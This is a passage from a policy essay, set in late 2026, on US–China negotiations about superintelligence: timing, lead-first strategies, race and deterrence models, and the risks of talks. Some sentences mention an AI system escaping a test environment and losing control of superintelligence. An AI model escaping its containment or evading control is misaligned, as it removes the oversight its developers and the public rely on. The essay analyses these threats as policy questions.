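Three cases are too few for a reliable average, and long stretches of the Cold War talks reflect a lack of will more than the difficulty of the subject. Still, the cases suggest that two years is a fairly optimistic assumption for reaching a binding agreement on superintelligence. Anyone who expects the technology within three years has little time to spare.

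### Waiting for a clearer subject

One argument for waiting is that it is hard to negotiate about something nobody has seen. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something "that, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable.

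Their reply is a good answer to someone who dismisses the danger, but it does not help a diplomat draft a clause. A better answer is that negotiators could write rules without first defining superintelligence. The rules could cover the size of a training run, or how much AI research a company hands over to AI. Similarly, port authorities quarantined ships for centuries before anyone knew what caused plague, using signs they could observe, such as where a ship had come from.

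Sullivan argues that governments should begin talks immediately, because the work is so unfamiliar that it will take a long time. He lists several ways in which AI is harder to negotiate about than nuclear weapons, though an official could also cite these as reasons to wait. Inspectors can count missiles but not algorithms. A hospital and an army can use the same model. The threats come from terrorists and misaligned systems as well as from states, and in the US, competing private companies control the technology. Experts also disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance.

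A government may also lack a position of its own. Congress, for example, has yet to pass a law regulating frontier AI. A delegation without a settled position might concede something its government would later want to keep, or promise restrictions that Congress would refuse to enact. If the Chinese delegation were better prepared, it could set the definitions.

Few strategists advocate doing nothing in the meantime. The closest thing to a worked-out policy of waiting is "Freedom of Action", which RAND, an American research organisation, proposes in a long paper summarised by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). RAND argues that because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold, the US should spend money now to keep its options open. It would build tools to track what frontier systems at home and abroad can do and how much compute they use, develop technology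 to verify agreements it might later want, and prepare emergency plans for crises.

A government could do much of this before opening negotiations, and would then negotiate better. But the strategy's stated aims include American geopolitical advantage as well as human survival. Chinese officials who saw only the preparations could reasonably see them as an attempt to win, so the delay might make them less willing to bargain.

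The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the two countries do some of the preparation jointly, using the existing dialogue to write guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures, so that a larger agreement remains possible. IFP notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on Washington to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. China Books Review's *Before parity* also argues that the two countries can take practical steps before the conditions for full governance exist.

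This weakens the case for keeping superintelligence off the agenda, but there is still a good case for postponing commitments. An official can ask a rival government what it considers dangerous AI self-improvement long before agreeing to prohibit such self-improvement.

### What a year's delay must buy

Waiting is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of a good agreement by enough to make up for the lost time. A simple model shows how much improvement an official should demand. Let *S(t)* be the probability that the critical capability, the point after which a deal would come too late, is still more than *t* years away. A deal takes *d* years to negotiate, and the government is considering a delay of *w* years. The negotiation succeeds with probability *q₀* if it begins now and *q₁* if it begins after the delay. Waiting is better when

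*q₁ / q₀ > S(d) / S(d + w)*

Take a deal that needs two years and a delay of one year. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Timelines | Chance the capability is more than 2 years off | Chance it is more than 3 years off | Improvement needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 65% | 50% | 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3 times |
| Slower | 90% | 85% | 0.90 / 0.85 = 1.06 times |

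If negotiators who started today would have a 30% chance of success, the year of preparation must raise that chance to 39% on the faster timelines, but only to about 32% on the slower ones, to justify waiting. On the faster timelines, waiting cannot be worthwhile if the present chance is above 77%, because the required chance, 1.3 times the present one, would exceed 100%.

People who disagree about waiting may therefore be disagreeing about how fast AI will progress. An official who expects slow progress needs only a small benefit from preparation, such as a clearer mandate from Congress, to justify waiting a year, while one who expects fast progress needs to know exactly what that year will achieve.

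The best reply from advocates of waiting is that preparation can shorten the negotiation. If a year of work at home cut the talks from two years to one, the government would finish on the same date, and any improvement in its chances of success would justify the delay. But some preparation has to be done with the other side. In the summer of 1958, before the formal test-ban talks, scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. Western scientists could have studied the question alone, but Moscow would have had little reason to trust their answer.

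The model also leaves out the damage from a failed early attempt. A collapse could discredit the subject, teach each side to expect bad faith, and make leaders reluctant to try again. Suppose a deal is worth 100 units and an early failure does 5 units of damage that a later failure would not. On the faster timelines, starting now with a 30% chance of success is worth (0.30 × 65) − (0.70 × 5) = 16 units. Waiting matches that with a 32% chance of success, so it has to multiply the chance of success by only about 1.07, rather than 1.3. Fairly small damage from an early failure can therefore remove most of the advantage of starting early.

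Other omissions favour an early start. Talks may reduce misunderstandings even if they never produce a deal, and a government that fails early has more time to try again. In the model, the chance of agreement also doesn't depend on how fast AI advances, but alarming progress could make leaders more willing to deal just as time was running out. The timelines are also fixed, although a government that used the year to race could bring the critical capability closer.

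### Winning first, then offering terms

In 2024 two influential writers argued for building a decisive lead before bargaining. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published his essay series *Situational Awareness* that June. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying that states that have superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't". He wanted the US and its allies to get there first, with a lead of perhaps a year or two that they could use to work on safety at the most dangerous moment. Once it was clear that the US would win, it would offer China a deal. The US would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

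Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente" of democracies. Its members would secure their supply chains, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them. Eventually even their worst adversaries would be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world".

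The strongest argument for gaining a lead before opening talks is that a government in a close race has trouble slowing down, even if it has promised to, because it fears that its rival will cheat. A government with a clear lead can risk a pause, has benefits to offer, and can survive being deceived for a while.

The closest historical precedent is discouraging. In 1946, when only the US had atomic bombs, it proposed placing atomic energy under international control and offered to give up its weapons once an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspection while the Americans kept their bombs, and tested its own in 1949. Aschenbrenner could reply that a lead in superintelligence would be far more overwhelming than a few early bombs, but such a lead would also be more frightening to the state receiving the offer.

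Aschenbrenner now forecasts superintelligence in 2028, which leaves little time for his plan. The forecast comes from a letter by his investment fund, reported in Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. If the forecast is right, the US has about two years to build an unmistakable lead, convince China that it has lost and negotiate the terms. Negotiating SALT I alone took longer than that, from the first session to the signature.

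Amodei has changed his position more than once. In 2017 he warned that a US–China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review. He proposed the entente in 2024, but his September 2026 plan includes coordination with China, and he says governments need not take its steps strictly in order. In November he praised the planned incident channel with China. He still wants the US to stay ahead, but no longer requires a decisive lead before talks.

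The two aims are hard to combine, because a government offered cooperation alongside a plan to hold it back has an obvious reason to suspect the offer. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the hostile Chinese response.

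### How large the lead is

By December 2026, China's best models trailed the strongest American ones by months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, was the strongest model whose weights anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's December comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Such comparisons cover only public models. American developers have stronger unreleased systems, so the real gap is probably larger, though outsiders cannot say by how much.

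The same lead in months also becomes a larger lead in what models can do when AI is improving faster. At the earlier rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month lead equaled about 7 points. At twice that rate, it would equal about 14.

Even so, the American lead looks too short for what lead-first advocates want to use it for. A lead of some months could not cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research unless China also slowed down or the US first widened the gap.

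Chips are the main means of widening the lead. Developers need them to train models and, increasingly, to run the AI systems that do their research, so a shortage slows both. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies held a substantial lead in compute and that their task was largely to avoid squandering it. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security at the company, had already told the US Senate that access to chips and chip-making tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains commercially from restrictions on them.

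However, evidence from a Chinese developer supports the basic point. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A new American rule restricts that access.

Triolo doubts that the controls can secure a lasting lead. DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models despite them, and Huawei is trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. The controls also harm the US, since Beijing retaliated by restricting critical minerals. In May 2025, Clark responded to the enthusiasm about DeepSeek by saying that the company might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Both men can be right, since the controls may have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them.

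A lead gives a government leverage only if the government is willing to trade part of that lead away. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the US to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to bring it to a mutual deal. The threat can work only if Beijing believes that Washington would relax the pressure in return for an agreement. If the US intended to keep its controls whatever China did, they would still slow Chinese developers but would give Beijing no reason to sign.

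If Huawei succeeds, American leverage will shrink, so the best time to trade it is before then. If the controls become more effective each year, as Moonshot expects, Washington might get better terms by waiting. Officials can't yet tell which will happen, but a government that plans to bargain from a lead needs to estimate when that lead will peak.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman reject the lead-first policy but accept its two main assumptions, which they argue make a race self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

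A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's superintelligence has reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip plants before the system is complete. It might use a cyberattack or a limited strike in the hope of avoiding full-scale war. The US could escape this danger if China did not understand the significance of superintelligence, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The US could try to work in secret, but the energy use, construction and supply chains would be hard to hide. China might also hold off attacking because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. If American security is poor, China can catch up by stealing the technology, and if security is excellent, an attack becomes China's main remaining option.

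If these assumptions are true, the risk of losing control is also higher. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep pace and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The advantage therefore depends on a very rapid leap in capability, which would give researchers the least time to learn how to control the system. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the company, official or agency in charge of it enormous power over the rest of its own country, which could end democracy in the US even though the race was meant to protect democracy from China.

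Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows their illustrative payoffs for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. On these numbers, holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, about 11%, so the two governments need very little trust in each other to hold back.

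The choice depends almost entirely on the 2, the value of winning alone. If a leader valued winning alone at 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would not race. Above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A president who believes American companies can control superintelligence will set this value high, while one who has read about GPT-6.1 Astra may set it lower. Sharing evidence of control failures could therefore do more to prevent a race than general assurances of goodwill.

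Another of their examples shows how talks could change a decision. Suppose the US sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. If the US regards a Chinese victory as being as catastrophic as losing control, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If talks and inspections lowered its estimate of the Chinese risk to 5%, holding back would become the safer choice, even if the US remained just as self-interested.

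Katzke and Futerman object only to a race for superintelligence. They say that the US can pursue a general technological advantage without such a race, so their argument is compatible with Sullivan's combination of competition and diplomacy.

The danger of war is the most speculative part of the case. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that seems harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an especially dangerous point of conflict. If Rendall and colleagues are right, a government would be most tempted to attack when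 its rival was visibly about to win, which is when Aschenbrenner planned to make his offer.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the same vulnerability could be a source of stability. Major powers may soon deter one another from building superintelligence because each can sabotage the other's projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would not make a bid for dominance because it could expect covert sabotage, then cyberattacks, and perhaps strikes on its data centres.

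Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may arise, not advocating attacks. If they are right, no government could complete a plan to win first. Talks would still be useful, because each side would need to know which projects the other would not tolerate, and would want assurance that ordinary data centres were safe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that effective deterrence would prevent a race, but doubt that deterrence would be safe. Threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. Developers will also try to protect their projects, and if they become very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike will remain. A government would then have to choose between accepting its rival's superintelligence and bombing a nuclear-armed state.

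Deterrence also depends on knowing when to act. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but they cannot measure how much of a company's research is done by AI. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not be sure of that, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less evidence. It might attack a project that posed no threat, or wait until sabotage could no longer stop one that did. Two governments relying on deterrence would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a bid for superintelligence. Otherwise they would be arguing about it during a confrontation, after the first act of sabotage.

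## Weighing what talks can cost and limiting the damage

If catastrophe is unlikely, talks are worth holding only if they do little harm. Critics see five ways they could do a lot of harm. A rival might use them to stall, learn secrets or extract concessions, or might suspend them to punish an unrelated act. Even friendly talks could leave a government feeling safer than it is. Officials can reduce each of these risks, although some precautions work against each other.

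### Stalling

A government that is behind in AI has an obvious reason to stall a faster rival by prolonging talks. Talks alone take up only a few officials' time, so stalling hurts the leader only if it holds something back during the talks, for example by postponing an export control or asking its companies to slow down.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and its companies work at two-thirds of their normal pace during a year of talks. They make eight months' progress while the rival makes twelve, so the lead shrinks to two months. If the companies instead carry on at full speed and the talks collapse, the lead is still six months.

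The best test of this worry is a US–China agreement on hacking. On 25 September 2015, President Barack Obama and Xi pledged that their governments would not hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for economic advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as stealing military plans. In the weeks before, American officials had disclosed that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, so Beijing had reason to promise something whether or not it meant to comply.

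*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, then examined whether the hacking had stopped. It covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served its interests. It counted 262 network intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the US. FireEye's monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016), reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

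However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and FireEye suggests several other causes. Xi was centralising China's military hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies had been publicly exposing Chinese operations since early 2013. In May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with economic espionage. In a longer version of the Reuters story carried by NDTV, Kevin Mandia of FireEye also credited the threat of sanctions, and an unnamed Obama administration official declined to say that China was fully complying.

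FireEye's figures may also exaggerate the fall. The blog emptywheel objected that the company did not show where the decline had occurred, and that victims might later ask it to investigate break-ins that had begun months or years earlier. Late discoveries would add most to the counts for the most recent months, so they probably explain only part of a decline that had lasted two years. The hacking also continued, with thirteen groups breaking into company networks in the US, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

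The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less goodwill to lose.

The promise seems to have helped for a while to hold down Chinese hacking, which American pressure and Xi's reforms had already reduced. If China had signed only to stall, its hackers would probably have carried on at their old rate. A respite of two or three years is a modest gain for companies protecting trade secrets, but it could matter far more if it came while researchers were learning to control superintelligence. Compliance with a promise about superintelligence would be harder to check, however, because American companies could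 search their own networks for intruders but cannot search a Chinese data centre for a secret training run.

The US kept its sanctions ready while it negotiated in 2015. A similar rule would limit stalling in talks over AI. Neither side would hold anything back for the sake of the talks until the other took a matching step. Washington followed the first half of that rule in November 2026, when it published new chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the Americans were the ones using talks as cover while they improved their position.

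### Disclosure

Even a discussion about safety can give away useful engineering knowledge. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket crashed just after launch with a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted an outside review, so Loral led one and passed findings to the Chinese side without an export licence. American officials said the advice could help China improve its missiles, and in 2002 Loral agreed to pay $14 million to settle the case. A detailed account of how an AI system escaped a test environment could carry the same risk, because it would describe the system and its safeguards. Negotiators therefore need to settle which technical topics are safe to share before they exchange any documents.

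Talks can also reveal how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which this knowledge can make a disaster more likely, even if nobody learns any technical secrets.

In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. If the winner has chosen safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

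Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team will overtake if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With half the enmity, it can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

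A team that knows its own capability but not its rival's takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
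| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Developers know a good deal about their own systems, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. In the first two rows, learning about the rival raises the risk. In the third row, enmity is low and differences in skill are smaller, so a team gains more by skimping on safety. In that case, knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own.

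These percentages are not forecasts, and the model makes a strong assumption: the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption by adding luck. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

*1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))*

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning. If *m* is 6, it gives 65%, and as *m* grows without limit the chance approaches certainty, as in the older model.

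When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting safety, so both states take more care. States that discover a large gap in their capabilities also compete less. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer.

They illustrate this with two Cold War races. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The boast was false, but American planners believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the US had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented much of that build-up. In the second case, accurate information sped up the race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Washington that the Soviet satellite programme was ahead of its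 own, and the US accelerated a programme it had not treated as urgent. Two chosen cases cannot confirm a theory, and fear for national prestige could also explain the American response to Sputnik.

AI may be in the dangerous part of the model. The best Chinese AI models trail the American ones by months, and if AI systems start to improve themselves, a small lead could quickly become decisive. But each side already knows a lot about the other's position. Anyone can use the leading American models, and Americans can download and test some of the best Chinese ones. The main secret is how capable the unreleased models are. A delegation could discuss safety without revealing that, and probably should.

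Some information about a rival is also worth having because it makes restraint possible. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing AI firms, finds that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot reliably observe whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for another to give up first. So a government might sensibly keep its best model's capabilities secret and still want both sides to be able to show that a large training run has ended.

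Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, makes a more practical case for talking. She argues that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. Without them, she said, the US would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (reported in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But Chinese officials can read her remarks too, and if they come to see the dialogue as a way of gathering intelligence, they will send people who know little and say little.

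Chu's argument applies equally to Beijing, so the US gains only if the American side learns more than it gives away. To make this more likely, a government can have technical staff approve in advance what its delegation may disclose, and release each item only after the other side has supplied something comparable. It can begin with failures that companies have already made public, since discussing them reveals little.

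### Concessions

A rival may ask for something in return for taking part, and China would most likely ask for chips. The United States and China have bargained over AI chips before. In July 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, three months after stopping them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets.

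The present talks make such deals easy to propose. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed trade and AI at the same September meeting. Bessent's department also helped write the new chip rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau is part of the Commerce Department. In that title, "super intelligence" means AI in general.

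The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad that could buy chips China could not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US export-control measure. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach it, far fewer than frontier developers use.

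A data centre that already supplies this much to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials think the risk of smuggling to China is high. Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt from the chip requirement if they meet reporting requirements.

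| Way for a Chinese company to get compute | American policy in early December 2026 | Could Washington take a concession back? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy H200 chips | Officials review each licence application | No, once the chips arrive |
| Buy better Nvidia chips | Not available under licence | No, once the chips arrive |
| Rent compute abroad, above the threshold | The supplier needs a licence, and officials review each application | Yes, by withdrawing the licence |
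| Use chips made in China | Outside the new rule, though the US also restricts chip-making tools | Not applicable |

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 the US stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China and began to consider each application, with conditions that include testing in the US. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story). If so, offering more H200s would gain Washington very little. Beijing would value access to better chips or to rented compute much more.

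China has objected strongly to the rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and said it ran counter to understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US enforced the rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that the dispute remained unresolved after the presidents met. Washington's motive was partly domestic. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

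Domestic politics also limits what American negotiators can offer. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in late November that the US would tighten its export controls on chips if it confirmed that some of the most advanced ones had reached China. It also reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expected both parties in the next Congress to support legislation on chip exports. If Congress writes the controls into law, a president can no longer relax them just by changing a regulation, and Chinese officials would have reason to doubt any offer to relax them.

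Chips can still be part of later negotiations, and they would be central to the mutual slowdown that Goldstein and Salib propose. But relaxing chip controls just to get a meeting would be a mistake. The government would give up its leverage before discussing any limits, and its rival would learn to demand concessions for the next meeting too.

An official can also offer concessions that are easy to withdraw if China breaks its promise. China could abandon a promise to limit training overnight, and the United States could not recall chips it had already shipped in return. Rented compute is a better concession because Washington could cut off access, although the Chinese company would keep whatever it had already trained. The November rule requires licences for rentals, so American negotiators could offer access in small amounts and withdraw it.

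### Hostage-taking

On 5 August 2022, days after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the US and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change. None of these was related to the visit. Climate talks resumed after Presidents Biden and Xi met that November, but they did not agree to reopen the military channels until November 2023. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held one round, eight months earlier.

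A government can use a channel as leverage when the other side values it more. American officials had said for years that they wanted military contacts to prevent accidents. Chinese officials worried that such contacts would make American forces more comfortable operating near China's coast, so China gave up less than the United States did when it suspended them. If Washington now declares that human survival depends on the AI dialogue, Beijing can demand more for keeping it open.

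The US has also called off meetings to express displeasure. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon crossed the US. Chinese officials planning an AI dialogue also have to allow for the US suspending it.

But two events suggest that the damage need not spread. The presidents agreed on the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons four months after China suspended the arms control talks, while their arms control officials were still not meeting. In November 2026, China did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the chip rule. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. However, both leaders wanted that summit to succeed, and a crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect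 the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations further.

If talks are suspended, losing a seminar on testing methods does little harm, but losing an incident channel could leave two governments unable to explain an AI accident just when they are most suspicious of each other. They should therefore set up the channel under a separate agreement, with a written commitment to keep it open whatever happens to the dialogue. Either government might still close the channel in a serious crisis, or keep it open and not answer, but closing it would at least require breaking a specific promise.

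Unofficial talks also provide some insurance, because they can continue when official ones stop. The Track 1.5 series that met in Beijing in August 2026 is more useful for this if it meets regularly while relations are good, since new contacts are hard to make during a crisis.

### False reassurance

Talks can also do harm by appearing to succeed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention had no inspections. Within about two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, which hid a vast weapons programme behind a civilian drug and vaccine business. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,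 defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1992.

Fear of the US could keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going even without an aggressive plan. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet biologists justified putting speed before safety by the fear that the US would catch up. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections the Soviet Union had no good way to confirm this. People who wanted to continue the work could always say that the Americans were cheating.

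Nixon had renounced biological weapons three years before the convention, so it did not cause the US to disarm. The convention had some value even while Moscow was breaking it, because Soviet leaders had to hide their programme, which made the work harder. After Sverdlovsk, the US could also demand an explanation under a treaty both countries had signed. The danger was in treating the Soviet signature as evidence of what Soviet laboratories were doing.

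Governments could make the same mistake with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Neither government has described a way to check whether the other is complying. Someone watching a drone strike cannot tell whether an officer approved the target or software selected it. The understanding may still influence how each army trains and buys equipment, but a defence ministry would be unwise to plan as though a human will always approve the other side's strikes.

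Even if an exchange of views produces no promises, it can reassure people too much, because voters and legislators may assume that the government is dealing with the problem. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News after the September summit that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it very hard to "take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

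A government can limit the damage by forbidding ministries to cancel or delay preparations at home because of a promise that nobody can check. They should go on securing model weights, testing frontier models and planning for loss of control as if the talks did not exist. It also helps if the officials who assess the rival's AI programme do not report to the negotiators, who have an interest in believing that their agreement works.

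### Telling progress from stalling

A rival that is stalling will do whatever looks cooperative and requires little sacrifice, so an official should give the most weight to behaviour that a stalling rival would avoid. The invented numbers below show how much difference this makes to an official who starts out thinking the rival is equally likely to be sincere or stalling.

| What the rival does | Chance if sincere | Chance if stalling | Official's new estimate that it is sincere |
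|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a delegation to the next session | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Names a duty officer who answers an unannounced test message | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Reports a serious AI incident of its own that nobody else had noticed | 30% | 3% | 91% |

A government that voluntarily reports an embarrassing failure gives strong evidence that it is sincere about the talks. Attendance gives almost none, although governments often announce it as an achievement. The absence of a report is only weak evidence of stalling, because a sincere government may have had no serious incident to report.

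People can judge the dialogue by the exchange of testing practices and the alert channel that Bessent spoke of in November. He also said that the need to engage in new areas of risk management would grow as AI advanced, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). Progress by the spring of 2027 would therefore mean that engineers had exchanged at least one written testing method, that duty officers had tested the channel, and that the agenda had grown to include a subject such as automated AI research. If by then the governments had only repeated that AI should benefit humanity, or were still discussing who should attend, an official should suspect stalling. Disorganisation would look much the same, so it would help to check first whether the official's own side has met its deadlines.

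The talks face two tests before then. At the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, Trump and Xi are due to deal with import duties and the future of their tariff truce, which will give each side a chance to trade AI commitments for something unrelated. The licence deadline for overseas data centres follows in February. If China responds by suspending the dialogue, that will show that its negotiators use it as leverage. If China instead retaliates through trade and keeps the dialogue going, the talks are more durable than critics expect.

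### When to suspend talks

A government should decide before the talks begin what would make it end them, because officials who have spent months negotiating find reasons to continue. If one part of the talks is causing harm, the government should suspend only that part.

- **Misuse of shared material.** If there is good evidence that the rival has used information from the talks to attack or copy a model, the government should stop technical exchanges.
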